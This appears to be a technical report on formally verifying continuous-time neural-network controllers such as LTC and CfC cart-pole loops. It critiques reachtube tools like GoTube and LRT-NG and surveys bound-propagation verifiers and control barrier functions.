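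Suppose a 12-dimensional flow preserves lengths in one direction and shrinks all the others almost to zero. If the starting ball has radius 1, the farthest states end up at a distance of 1 from the centre. With μ = 1.1, the tube is wide enough only if some sample reaches a distance of at least 0.91. A random point on the ball's surface has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching that distance, so 99 per cent confidence requires about 276,000 samples. The formula gives 99 per cent confidence after only about 1,300 samples, when the actual chance that the tube is wide enough is about 2 per cent. A typical tube then has a radius of 0.90, so the farthest states lie 0.1 outside it.

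SLR would avoid this mistake because climbing from any sample leads to the farthest point, but GoTube doesn't climb. The main text of the GoTube paper doesn't give the formula for the coverage probability, but it lists the inputs as γ, the cap radii, the number of dimensions and the starting radius. The cap positions are not among them, so GoTube probably has the same problem.

The LTC results are at least compatible with the search having missed the farthest point. When the confidence level rose from 90 to 99 per cent, the tube's average volume grew from 2.6 × 10⁻³⁷ to 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷, or about 5 per cent in radius. Since μ was the same, the increase came from samples that strayed farther than any in the smaller set. If the search had already found the farthest point, the volume would not have grown. The error is probably modest, and an analyst could allow for it with a wider margin, but the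 stated confidence would no longer be the tube's actual confidence.

### What the quantile assumes

SLR guarantees that every point in a cap stays within the limit, but GoTube's caps depend on the estimate Δλ, so a cap may contain a point that exceeds the limit. With γ = 0.01, GoTube uses the quantile at √0.99, or about 99.5 per cent. Some cases lie above that quantile, and the farthest point may be one of them.

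The sample also contains little information about how the stretching factor varies over short distances. In 12 dimensions, two random points on the surface are typically about 1.4 starting radii apart, and only one pair in 22,000 lies within half a radius. GoTube therefore mostly measures variation across the whole ball, then applies that measurement within a single cap, where the factor may vary much more sharply.

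Suppose the neurons amplify one small patch of starting states, a millionth of the surface, and send the cart the wrong way from there. A run with 10,000 samples has a 1 per cent chance of hitting that patch. In the other 99 per cent of runs, m, λₓ and Δλ look normal, and GoTube returns a tube that leaves those trajectories out. An interval method would avoid this error because its bound on the stretching factor covers the patch without relying on samples.

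Gruenbacher and colleagues state the theorem for the largest distance among any m points of the starting ball, rather than over the whole ball. The quantile supports this only for points drawn at random, so the guarantee concerns typical starts and doesn't exclude a rare bad one. The theorem would cover the whole ball if "any" included deliberately chosen points, since one of them could be the farthest, but the quantile doesn't support that reading.

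In her 2023 thesis, Neubauer instead describes Δλ as the upper end of a confidence interval for the mean variation, computed with Student's t-distribution. A bound on the mean does not bound the largest value. If 99 pairs in 100 have a variation of 1 and one has 50, the mean is about 1.5, and more samples only bring the interval closer to 1.5. In the numerical example above, Δλ = 1.5 gives a cap radius of 0.21 and Δλ = 50 gives 0.08. In 12 dimensions the larger cap covers more than 30,000 times the area of the smaller one, so the choice of Δλ can change the reported confidence drastically.

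These objections may matter little for the cart-pole test. The starting radius was 0.0001, and the flow over such a small ball is probably close to linear, so the stretching factor hardly varies. They matter more for the large starting sets on which GoTube has its advantage. Neubauer herself describes the drawback of the statistical approach as "a weaker assurance".

### Errors in the solver

The theorems assume that the simulated trajectories are exact solutions, but an ordinary solver makes a small error at every step and gives no guaranteed bound on the total. If no computed trajectory is off by more than ε, adding ε to every radius would keep solver error from invalidating the guarantee, but GoTube does not do this.

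Solver error probably has a small effect in the 10-second LTC run. The flow stretched starting differences about 200-fold, and it stretches early solver errors similarly. An early error of one millionth would grow to about 0.0002, or 1 per cent of the tube's average radius. Errors from later steps add to this, and stiff equations make them harder to control. A sound solver could supply ε for each trajectory, but it would need more computing time.

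### How many samples does a sphere need?

The flaw in the coverage formula disappears if every cap has the same size. Gruenbacher and colleagues use this device in their theorem on SLR's running time, where they replace all caps with the smallest one. If a cap covers a share a of the surface, the number of random samples needed for one of the caps to contain the farthest point with probability 1 − γ is

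N = ln γ / ln(1 − a)

The share a falls steeply as dimensions are added. The table gives N for 99 per cent confidence and for caps whose radius is one half or one tenth of the starting radius. The 4-dimensional case covers the cart and pole alone, and the 12-dimensional case adds the eight neurons. The 30-dimensional case is roughly the size of a loop with 19 neurons and an 11-state vehicle model.

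| States | Samples, cap radius one half | Samples, cap radius one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 175 | 22,000 |
| 12 | 100,000 | 4 trillion |
| 30 | 76 billion | 6 × 10³⁰ |

With the larger caps, each additional plant or neuron state slightly more than doubles the number of samples. For the Dubins car, GoTube processed 20,000 samples in an hour. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take five hours, and 76 billion would take more than 400 years.

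With μ = 1.1, caps near the farthest point can have a radius of at most a tenth of the starting radius, because a sample there has only a tenth of m to spare and the stretching factor is at least m divided by the starting radius. These caps are smaller than necessary. In the example with one dominant direction, 276,000 samples were enough, not 4 trillion, because the distance hardly changes near its maximum. But a method can use this only if the shape of the flow is known, and a guarantee that holds for every flow cannot assume a particular shape.

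The 2020 paper itself gives a running time that grows exponentially with the dimension and logarithmically with the confidence. Its simplified bound is even more pessimistic than the table. In that bound, the number of samples N grows like (δ₀/r)²ⁿ for a starting radius δ₀, a cap radius r and n states. Taken literally, it allows 77 million samples for 12 states and the larger caps, compared with 100,000 in the table.

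Gruenbacher and colleagues concede that the number of samples tends to grow very large when γ is very small or μ is very close to 1, and that performance depends exponentially on the dimension. They respond that GoTube beat the interval-based tools "in all cases", but their results for the robot arm and the heart cell contradict this. They also conclude that excess width is a worse problem than the number of samples in high dimensions. That conclusion is based on systems with at most 16 states, and by the calculation above a system with 30 states would need about 35,000 times as many samples as one with 16, even with the larger caps.

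## What did the cart-pole results prove about safety?

LRT-NG and GoTube share one LTC control task, a cart-pole steered by eight neurons. The system has 12 state variables. LRT-NG proved that if it starts within 0.0001 of the state where the pole leans by 0.001 radians and the other 11 variables are zero, it stays inside the computed tube for 0.35 seconds. GoTube's property covers 10 seconds, but it holds with a stated confidence and only at chosen moments.

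Neither property includes a limit on the pole's lean. Neubauer writes that LRT-NG "guarantees safety", but she defines safety as never reaching an unsafe state, which a tube alone cannot prove.

### The missing unsafe set

Gruenbacher and colleagues did not check LRT-NG's tube against an unsafe set. In the GoTube paper, they claim safety guarantees "if a set of states to be avoided is given", but they give no such set for the cart-pole.

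In Gruenbacher and colleagues' instructions for the published GoTube code, a test problem consists of a centre, a radius, the number of states and a formula for the rates of change. The main options set the time span, time step, number of samples, confidence and tightness. None of these specifies a region to avoid, and neither does *table4.sh*, the file that reruns the cart-pole comparison over 0.35 and 10 seconds.

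Neubauer's thesis does compare tubes with a box of unsafe states in one example, the Dubins car. LRT-NG's tube overlapped the box, although no simulated path entered the box, and GoTube's tube stayed clear of it. The car steers by a fixed formula and has no neural network.

For the cart-pole, the tools bounded what Neubauer calls robustness, the largest distance between a disturbed trajectory and the undisturbed one. Robustness does not imply that the pole is upright, because nearby trajectories also stay close together when the pole hangs straight down.

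### From a volume to an angle

The researchers report the tubes' volumes, and the equivalent radii given so far come from the formula for the volume of a ball of radius r in n dimensions:

V = π^(n/2) / Γ(n/2 + 1) · rⁿ

where Γ is the gamma function, which for even n makes the denominator the factorial of n/2. For n = 12 the factor in front of r¹² is π⁶/720 = 1.335, so

r = (V / 1.335)^(1/12)

LRT-NG's average volume of 4.49 × 10⁻³³ gives 3.36 × 10⁻³³ after the division, and the twelfth root of that is the radius, 0.0020. The last column of the table shows the worst-case angle, where the whole radius lies in the direction of the pole's lean.

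| Set | Average volume | Volume / 1.335 | Radius | As a lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ball | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.006° |
| LRT-NG, 0.35 s | 4.49 × 10⁻³³ | 3.36 × 10⁻³³ | 0.0020 | 0.11° |
| GoTube, 0.35 s | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.0009 | 0.05° |
| GoTube, 10 s | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 6.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.021 | 1.2° |

The team trained its controllers in Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated control tasks. Gym's cart-pole simulator, CartPole-v1, ends a run and counts it as a failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees (0.209 radians) or the cart is more than 2.4 metres from the centre.

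One ball could be larger than average, but the average limits its size. *table4.sh* sets a time step of 0.01 seconds, so the 10-second tube has 1,000 balls. Even if one ball accounted for the total volume, its volume would be 1,000 times the average and its radius 1.78 times that of a ball of average volume (the twelfth root of 1,000). No ball therefore has a radius above 0.037, or 2.1 degrees.

The tube therefore avoids both failure limits if, on the trajectory from the centre of the starting ball, the pole never leans by more than 9.8 degrees and the cart stays within 2.36 metres. Anyone with the code could check this by simulating one trajectory. Even if GoTube's sampling had missed the farthest trajectory and the true radius were twice as large, that radius would be 4.2 degrees. The controller probably keeps the pole up from these starts, but the published results don't include the check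 needed to show it.

This bound assumes that the sets are balls, as the GoTube paper describes them. The code also has an option for ellipsoids in *dynamics.py*. For an ellipsoid, the twelfth root gives only the geometric mean of the 12 half-lengths, and one of them can be far longer than that mean.

LRT-NG uses ellipsoids, and its average volume is consistent with an ellipsoid that has eleven half-lengths of 0.001 and a twelfth of 3.4. If the longest axis lay along the pole's angle, the ellipsoid would include a lean of 3.4 radians, which is more than half a turn. LRT-NG also intersects each ellipsoid with a ball, which may rule out such a shape, but Gruenbacher and colleagues do not report the ball's radius. The volume alone therefore doesn't prove that the pole stays up for 0.35 seconds.

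### A third of a second and a full episode

A full episode in the simulator lasts 10 seconds, in 500 steps of 0.02 seconds. GoTube's tube covers the whole episode. LRT-NG's tube lasts 0.35 seconds, which covers 17 full steps and 3.5 per cent of the episode.

A controller that did nothing would also get through 0.35 seconds from this start. According to the team's cart-pole equation, an unpushed pole's small lean grows in proportion to cosh(3.97·t). A lean of 0.001 radians grows to 0.0021 after 0.35 seconds and takes about 1.5 seconds to reach 12 degrees. A constant push of 10 newtons would tip the pole past 12 degrees in 0.17 seconds. So a check over 0.35 seconds could expose a controller that pushes hard in the wrong direction, but not one that does nothing.

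The 10-second tube is better evidence that the controller works. If the push did not respond to the pole, a trajectory that started 0.0001 from the centre could be 0.08 from the centre's trajectory after 1.5 seconds, which is more than twice the largest possible radius of the tube. The controller that GoTube analysed must therefore react to the pole, which supports the view that the printed LTC equation omits the sensor term by mistake.

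At 95 per cent confidence per moment, the theorem allows an average of 50 of the 1,000 balls to be too small. The gaps between moments matter less for the LTC, because even the strongest push changes the pole's turning speed by only about 15 radians per second every second, which can add just 0.04 degrees to the lean in the 0.01 seconds between moments. For the CT-RNN controller, *table4.sh* sets a time step of 0.1 seconds, in which the same push could add 4.3 degrees, a third of the way to the failure limit.

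### A trillion starting balls

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws each of the four cart and pole states at random between −0.05 and 0.05. These ranges form a four-dimensional box with side 0.1 and volume 0.0001. The neurons always start at zero, so only the four-dimensional slice of the starting ball counts. Its volume is

(π²/2) · (0.0001)⁴ = 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁶

A random start therefore falls inside the analysed ball about five times in a trillion.

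The simulator's starting range is a box with about 200 billion times the volume of one ball of the tested size, but covering it takes more balls than that because they have to overlap. One trillion balls are enough. A four-dimensional cube with side 0.0001 has a half-diagonal of 0.0001, so it just fits inside one ball, and 1,000⁴, or one trillion, of these cubes fill the box. At one second per ball, a trillion would take about 32,000 years.

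Using wider balls sharply reduces the number needed. If the flow stretched them by the same factor, a starting radius of 0.00057 would give a tube with a largest radius of 12 degrees. Covering the range would then take about a billion balls, even if every centre's trajectory stayed exactly upright. One ball of radius 0.1 would cover the whole box, but with the same stretching its tube would have a radius of about 21, which is useless for an angle in radians. Needing so many balls also weakens a statistical guarantee, because 95 per cent confidence allows 50 million tubes in a billion to be too small.

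### From the equations to a running controller

Both tools analysed a set of differential equations, and a controller that runs on a computer differs from them in several ways.

The largest difference is probably the push, which can take any value between −10 and 10 newtons in the equations. The standard simulator accepts only a full push to the left or right. One full push lasting 0.02 seconds changes the pole's turning speed by 0.29 radians per second, about eight times the largest radius of GoTube's 10-second tube. A run in the standard simulator would therefore leave the tube at the first step, unless the push in the equations were within about 1.3 newtons of the simulator's. Gruenbacher and colleagues do not explain how they connected a controller with a continuous output to this simulator. A real motor can apply intermediate forces, so a real cart might match the equations better than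 the simulator does.

A running controller also reads its sensors at intervals and holds its push constant in between, whereas in the equations the push responds at every instant. During a 0.02-second step, a lean that the controller has not yet measured grows by about 8 per cent. A good controller can handle that, but a proof has to include it. GoTube's published code can't represent such a controller directly, because it takes a single formula for the rate of change, and a held push needs a stored value that jumps at every update. *dynamics.py* also stops with an error if the rate at time 0 differs from the rate at time 1.

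Gym's simulator advances the cart and pole by explicit Euler steps, so its pole falls more slowly than in the exact solution of the equation. After 1.5 seconds, an unpushed pole leans about a fifth less in the simulator. The neurons' solver adds its own error.

A smaller difference is that the analysed equations use 9.81 m/s² for gravity, whereas the cart-poles in Gym and TigerControl, another library of control problems, use 9.8. LRT-NG's interval arithmetic also allows for rounding in its own calculation but not in the controller. This difference is likely to matter least, because one operation on ordinary 32-bit numbers has a relative rounding error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

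### Carrying a proof over to a stepped system

If the difference between two versions of a system has a proven bound, a proof about one version can serve for the other. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, derived such a bound for neural ODEs and residual networks. A residual network adds the output of a function to its input, y = u + f(u), which is one explicit Euler step of length 1 for the equation dx/dt = f(x). By Taylor's theorem, the exact solution at time 1 differs from y by

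ε = ½ · f′(x) · f(x)

where f′ is the matrix of derivatives of f, and x is some state that the solution passes through on the way. The theorem doesn't identify this state. Sayed and colleagues therefore compute a reachtube of the neural ODE from time 0 to time 1 and enclose the values of ε over the whole tube. Adding these errors to the residual network's reachable set gives a set that contains the neural ODE's. For a proof in the other direction, they add the errors with reversed signs to the neural ODE's reachable set. If the enlarged set lies inside the safe set, the second model is safe too.

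A single leaking neuron illustrates the method. Suppose it follows dx/dt = −0.5·x and starts between 0.9 and 1.1. One Euler step of length 1 gives results between 0.45 and 0.55. The error is 0.125·x for a value of x reached during the step. Since x stays between 0.546 and 1.1, the error lies between 0.068 and 0.138. Adding the error range to the Euler range gives 0.518 to 0.688, which contains the exact range of 0.546 to 0.667.

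This form of Taylor's theorem holds for one state variable at a time. With several variables, each may need a different x, so the actual error can lie outside the set that Sayed and colleagues define. This problem doesn't affect their numerical example because they enclose the errors in a box, which contains every combination of the separate values.

That example is the five-neuron CT-RNN that settles at the origin, one of Musau and Johnson's test problems. The safe set was a rectangle for two of the five states, and the proof succeeded in both directions. The largest error in any state was 0.064, while an older formula gave 0.64, which was too loose to prove safety. Unlike the cart-pole studies, this one tested a safe set, but the network did not control a plant.

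For a step of length Δt, the error formula gains a factor of Δt². With steps of 0.02 seconds, the lean's error per step is 0.0002 times the pole's turning acceleration, so an acceleration of 1 radian per second squared gives an error of 0.0002 radians, twice the radius of the starting ball. An episode has 500 steps, and each step stretches or shrinks earlier errors. The total never exceeds 50 times the error of one step if every step shrinks earlier errors by 2 per cent, but it can reach 14,000 times that error over an episode if every step enlarges them by 1 per cent. Sayed and colleagues treat a single step and leave networks with several blocks to future work, so a proof for the cart-pole would also need a bound on how errors grow over time.

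Their method also needs a reachtube of the differential equations in both directions, so for the LTC loop it would start from either LRT-NG's sound tube, which covers 0.35 seconds, or GoTube's statistical one. It requires f to have bounded derivatives, which excludes a controller that switches between full left and full right. An LTC with the fused solver would need its own error formula, since a fused step differs from an explicit Euler step. For a real cart, only the controller updates in discrete steps, so the bound would have to treat the neurons and the plant separately.

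The table shows what the researchers established for the cart-pole and the five-neuron network. In the cart-pole rows, "close starts" are starting states within 0.0001 of the one tested state.

| Property | System | Horizon | Guarantee | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close starts stay in LRT-NG's tube | Cart-pole, 8 LTC neurons | 0.35 s | Sound | Failure limits, other starts, stepped control |
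| Close starts lie in GoTube's ball at each of 1,000 moments | Cart-pole, 8 LTC neurons | 10 s | Statistical, 95% per moment | Failure limits, other starts, stepped control, solver error |
| Close starts stay in LRT-NG's tube | Cart-pole, 8 CT-RNN neurons | 1 s | Sound | Failure limits, other starts, stepped control |
| Close starts lie in GoTube's ball at each of 100 moments | Cart-pole, 8 CT-RNN neurons | 10 s | Statistical, 95% per moment | Failure limits, other starts, stepped control, solver error, motion between moments |
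| Two states end in a safe rectangle (Sayed and colleagues) | 5-neuron CT-RNN and its one-step version, no plant | 1 time unit | Sound | Several steps, any plant, LTC neurons |

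## Does the closed form make verification easier?

Hasani and colleagues, who designed the CfC, wrote in 2022 that it would be useful to assess whether a network is easier to verify through its differential equation or through its closed form. The closed form has no differential equation for the neurons, so it avoids the stiffness that made LRT-NG take 350,000 time steps to cover 0.35 seconds of the LTC cart-pole. But a verifier must instead carry bounds through a chain of network updates, one per sensor reading.

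### A controller that jumps and a plant that flows

A CfC controller recomputes its state each time a sample arrives, and the cart and pole keep moving between samples. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) models such loops with a plant whose state changes continuously and a controller that runs once per period. The model allows the controller up to a full period to compute its command, so a proof also has to cover the plant's motion during that delay.

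For each control period, a verifier can first pass the possible readings and neuron states through the CfC formula to get the possible pushes and new neuron states. A reachability tool then computes the plant's motion under a constant push, which involves only the four cart and pole states. At 50 updates a second, the formula runs about 18 times in 0.35 seconds. The controller's computer runs the same formula, so the verifier has no solver error to bound for the controller, though rounding error remains.

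Verification is difficult because the chain of updates is long. A 10-second run contains 500 updates, and each takes the previous state as an input, so the verifier must analyse 500 linked copies of the network. With eight neurons, these copies contain 4,000 gates and 8,000 products. Driving needs longer chains. Hasani and colleagues tested CfCs in a car on a 1-kilometre private road at 30 kilometres per hour, with a camera that took 30 frames per second, so one trip lasts two minutes and contains 3,600 updates.

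The controller's memory adds work because the analyst has to track which neuron states can occur with which plant states. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) notes that its approach would extend to recurrent controllers, but the verification query would be more complex.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares two ways to verify a long chain of network copies. A one-shot check puts every copy into a single logical formula and uses a solver to determine whether any run violates the requirement. With 500 copies, the formula can be too large for the solver. A recursive check handles a few steps at a time, encloses the result in a rectangle and starts the next check from that rectangle. Each query is much smaller, but the excess width of each rectangle carries over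 to the next.

An analyst could verify an LTC in the same way, using the fused solver's update instead of the differential equation. That update consists of sums, products, sigmoids and one division. The designers' code takes six fused steps per input by default, so a 10-second run would contain 3,000 linked steps, compared with 500 for the closed form. By this comparison, the closed form makes the chain one-sixth as long but leaves the same kind of verification problem.

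### Bounds through a gate

For one neuron, the CfC update is

x = s·g + (1 − s)·h, with the gate s = σ(−f·t)

The sigmoid never decreases, so the ends of the interval for f·t give the ends of the interval for the gate s. If f·t lies between −1.39 and 1.39, s lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With a fixed sampling period, t is a constant, but if samples arrive irregularly, t is also an interval and the verifier has one more product, f·t, to bound.

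Suppose that g and h both lie between 0.8 and 0.9. The new state is an average of the two with weights s and 1 − s, so it also lies between 0.8 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic treats s and 1 − s as unrelated numbers, each between 0.2 and 0.8. Each product then lies between 0.16 and 0.72, and their sum between 0.32 and 1.44. This range is about 11 times as wide as the true one, and it extends above 1, the upper limit for the state of a default CfC. To reach 1.44, s and 1 − s would both have to be 0.8, which is impossible because they sum to 1. This error is another case of the dependency problem.

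A rule designed for gates removes the error. For any fixed s, x is smallest when g and h are both smallest, and largest when both are largest. With g and h fixed, x changes linearly with s, so the verifier needs to check only the two ends of the gate's interval for each limit. In the example, this gives exactly 0.8 and 0.9. The rule is exact when s, g and h can vary independently. In a CfC they can't, because f, g and h share their first layers, so the true range may be narrower still. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to track how f, g and h depend on their shared inputs.

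Linear relaxation does this. It replaces each nonlinear operation with two linear functions, one that never lies above it and one that never lies below it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the standard bounds for a product, known as McCormick envelopes. For the product of s and g in the example, two of them are

s·g ≥ 0.8·s + 0.2·g − 0.16

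s·g ≤ 0.9·s + 0.2·g − 0.18

The same bounds hold for (1 − s)·h, with 1 − s in place of s and h in place of g. Adding the two lower bounds gives

x ≥ 0.8·s + 0.8·(1 − s) + 0.2·(g + h) − 0.32 = 0.48 + 0.2·(g + h)

The gate cancels out, so x is at least 0.8 because g and h are. In the same way, the upper bounds on g and h show that x is at most 0.9, so linear relaxation recovers the exact range. It also gives a bound that is linear in g and h, which the verifier can trace back through the earlier layers to the previous state and the sensor readings.

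The upper limit for x depends on which upper bound for s·g the verifier uses. McCormick's other upper bound, 0.8·s + 0.8·g − 0.64, gives a limit of 0.96. Any weighted average of the two upper bounds is also valid, so a verifier can search for the one that gives the tightest limit.

The bounds for sigmoid and tanh leave a gap wherever the function curves, and the gap grows with the width of the interval. Splitting the input range into pieces, bounding each piece and taking the worst result reduces this gap. Splitting also tightens plain interval arithmetic. If the gate's interval has width w, interval arithmetic puts x between 0.8·(1 − w) and 0.9·(1 + w). Splitting the gate's range in half narrows the result to 0.56 to 1.17, and 54 pieces bring both limits to within 0.01 of the true ones.

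| Method | Range for the new state |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.32 to 1.44 |
| Interval arithmetic, gate range split in two | 0.56 to 1.17 |
| Linear relaxation, other upper bound | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Linear relaxation, best bounds | 0.80 to 0.90 |

Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of the 12 states in the eight-neuron cart-pole loop produces 4,096 boxes, and doing the same for a loop with 23 states produces 8.4 million. According to Li and colleagues, a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Their verifier also splits only one input at a time, choosing the one with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound.

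### Which verifiers can handle a CfC?

Li and colleagues' tutorial uses the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with repeated splitting. It supports every operation in the CfC formula: weighted sums, addition, subtraction, multiplication, sigmoid and tanh. The designer chooses the activation function in the shared layers, so anyone who plans to verify a CfC should pick one that the tool supports, such as ReLU, tanh or GELU.

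α,β-CROWN, which won the international competition for neural network verifiers in 2023 and 2024, can also split the range of an operation inside the network, as well as the range of an input. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduces this extension, called GenBaB, for operations including sigmoid, tanh and the multiplications inside LSTMs. GenBaB works out good splitting points in advance and looks them up during verification. An LSTM multiplies its memory by sigmoid gates, so GenBaB already handles the kind of product found in a CfC.

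α,β-CROWN also supports sine, cosine and division, so an analyst could write one step of the simulated cart-pole, including the CfC, as a single function and use the tool to bound the next state. The controllers in the tutorial have no memory, so the analyst would have to add the neurons' states to the plant's state, as LRT-NG's developers did for the LTC. The standard simulator's switch between a full left and a full right push would need separate treatment, because linear upper and lower bounds cannot fit closely around a jump.

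The tutorial's reachable-set method applies to discrete-time systems, so a proof about a real cart would also have to cover the motion between samples.

The tutorial's method builds a reachtube by bounding one step, enclosing the result in a box and repeating. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, so the wrapping effect returns. If each step made the box 1 per cent wider than necessary and this excess compounded, the box after 500 steps would be about 145 times too wide. Bounding ten steps at once would leave only 50 boxes and, with the same excess per box, a factor of 1.6. But each query would contain ten copies of the network, which would loosen the linear bounds and force the verifier to split more often.

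### How far verifiers get with memory in the loop

Results for simpler recurrent controllers give an idea of what is feasible. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verified recurrent networks that balance a cart-pole. They wrote the requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the pole always stays within this angle" or "the pendulum eventually points upwards". Their method first tries to verify a requirement by propagating bounds through time. If that fails, it turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative gets one of these variables, which records whether the ReLU is on or off.

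The cart-pole tests used three controllers and four limits on the pole's lean, from 4.5 to 18 degrees. The cart started in the centre of its track with the pole upright. The search had a maximum depth of nine steps and a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Controller | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 neurons | Fails at all four limits | 2.0 to 2.7 s |
| Two layers of 16 neurons | Proof for unlimited time at all four limits | 5.3 to 11.7 s |
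| One layer of 32 neurons | Invariant set found at one limit; the other runs took far longer | 41 s, 7,571 s and two runs over 10,000 s |

The proofs for the second controller hold for unlimited time, although nine simulator steps cover only 0.18 seconds. The method collects all the states that the loop can reach in one step, two steps and so on. If a further step adds no new states, the collection is a forward invariant set. Another variant starts from all possible states and checks whether all of them satisfy the requirement after a few steps. An invariant set would help a CfC even more than tighter bounds would, because the proof would need only a few copies instead of a chain of 500.

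The two larger controllers both have 32 neurons, but verification took less than 12 seconds for one and exceeded 10,000 seconds for the other, so the number of neurons is again a poor guide to difficulty. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the cart-pole's trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear ones, so their proofs cover the approximated cart-pole.

Their results list the 41-second run under the tightest limit, 4.5 degrees, which looks wrong. A pole that never leans past 4.5 degrees never leans past 18 degrees either, so the looser limits should have been no harder to verify. The same team's results for a simulated moon lander have a similar oddity, and both would disappear if the columns ran from the loosest limit to the tightest.

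The lander tests show how run time grows when no invariant set helps. They checked whether a controller with two layers of 32 neurons keeps the lander's tilt within a limit after a given number of steps. An older method, which unrolls the network into one large memoryless network, took 8,649 seconds for five steps at the limit listed as 6 degrees and ran out of time at six steps. The new method took 50 seconds for five steps and 396 seconds for ten, so its run time grew by about 50 per cent per step. At that rate, it would reach the 10,000-second time limit at around step 18. Bound propagation on its own settled only the first two or three steps.

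Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact reachable sets for loops with ReLU networks. They describe each set with continuous and binary variables, adding one binary variable for every ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign. Ten neurons that stayed uncertain for 500 steps would add 5,000. The user can cap the number of binary variables, but the method then treats exactly only the ReLUs whose approximation would enlarge the set most, and the resulting set is larger than the exact one.

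The example examines a ten-neuron network five steps into a run. A single network models both the plant, a mass pushed along a line, and its controller. The result therefore holds for the trained network, and a proof about the real mass would also need a bound on the network's modeling error.

Both exact methods rely on ReLU consisting of two straight pieces. A CfC's sigmoids, tanhs and products cannot be described exactly this way. Approximating each one would take several pieces, and so several integer variables, where a ReLU needs one variable. Hosseini and colleagues say their formulation can accommodate LSTMs, but their experiments used plain recurrent networks. Verifying a CfC would probably take longer per step than verifying a ReLU network of the same size, although nobody seems to have measured this.

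### Why a proof about a CfC does not cover an LTC

A proof that a trained CfC keeps the pole up would not carry over to an LTC trained on the same task. The two networks are different functions with different weights, and they can both do well on the same data but behave differently elsewhere. For example, suppose two controllers act on the simplified pole dy/dt = y + u. The first always applies u = −2·y, which returns the pole to upright from any lean. The second does the same up to 5 degrees and stops pushing beyond that. The two act identically on data in which the lean never exceeds 5 degrees. But if the pole starts at 6 degrees, the second controller lets it pass 12 degrees after 0.7 seconds.

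The CfC's derivation does not close this gap, because its error bound does not cover the final formula. Hasani and colleagues also give a procedure for converting a trained LTC network into a closed-form network with the same parameters, without separate training. As printed, the procedure adds one term per connection, and each term tends towards that connection's target level A. A neuron with two connections and A = 1 for both therefore tends towards 2, although the LTC neuron's state stays between 0 and 1. The researchers measured a small average error when they converted a driving network, so their code probably differs from the printed procedure.

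A safety proof for a CfC could carry over to an LTC if it tolerated enough error. The analyst would have to prove that the pole stays up under every push within some distance δ of the CfC's, and that the LTC's push always lies within δ of the CfC's for the same history of readings. For two separately trained networks, δ might have to be as large as the whole range of the push, which would make the proof useless. Transferring a proof from an LTC to a CfC is just as hard, so the reachtubes for the LTC cart-pole give no guarantee for a CfC, including the one that did best in the drone tests.

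### The search for a published proof

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no safety proof for a CfC controller. One was for "formal verification of closed-form continuous-time (CfC) neural network controller", and the other was for work since 2024 on formal verification, safety guarantees and reachability for liquid neural networks, including CfCs. Neither covered the wider web or the news, so a proof could exist in a thesis, a company document or a journal article without a preprint.

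## Can safety be built into the controller when it cannot be verified afterwards?

Some designers of liquid networks, including Hasani, Lechner and Rus, also worked on guaranteeing safety without analysing the network. In their approach, the network proposes a command, and a small calculation changes it if it could lead to an unsafe state. The proof concerns only this calculation, so the network can be of any type or size. The calculation uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the plant is from the set of unsafe states.

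### A barrier for a car that follows another

In *BarrierNet*, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) require each car to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Let z be the gap in metres, v the car's speed, w the speed of the car in front and u the car's acceleration. The barrier function is

b = z − 1.8·v

and the safe set contains all states in which b is at least 0. The car stays in this set if b never falls faster than in proportion to its own value:

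db/dt ≥ −p·b

Here p is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition implies b(t) ≥ b(0)·e^(−p·t), so b never becomes negative if it starts at 0 or above. The gap changes at the rate w − v and the speed at the rate u, so db/dt = w − v − 1.8·u. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ (w − v + p·b) / 1.8

The rule about the gap has become a limit on the acceleration, which a computer can evaluate at any moment.

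Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s behind one driving at 15 m/s, and p is 0.5 per second. At a gap of 50 metres, b is 14 and the car may accelerate at up to 1.1 m/s². At 40 metres, b is 4 and the car must brake at 1.7 m/s² or more. At 36 metres, b is 0 and it must brake at 2.8 m/s² or more. With p = 2, the car could still accelerate at 40 metres, so a larger p lets it get closer before it must brake.

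The condition printed in *BarrierNet* swaps the two speeds. At a distance of 36 metres, it would allow the faster car to accelerate at 2.8 m/s². This is probably a misprint, because the simulated cars kept their distance.

Some rules need an extra step because db/dt doesn't contain u. If the rule were only that the gap must exceed 5 metres, for example, db/dt would be w − v. In such cases the designer defines ψ = db/dt + p₁·b and applies the barrier condition to ψ instead. Keeping ψ at or above 0 also keeps b at or above 0, provided both start there.

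A function b is a control barrier function only if, in every state of the safe set, the plant has an available command that meets the condition. In the example, the brakes must always be strong enough to meet it.

### The condition as a trainable layer

BarrierNet puts this limit into the last layer of a network. The earlier layers propose an acceleration r, and the last layer solves a small optimisation problem:

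minimise (u − r)², subject to u ≤ (w − v + p·b)/1.8 and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

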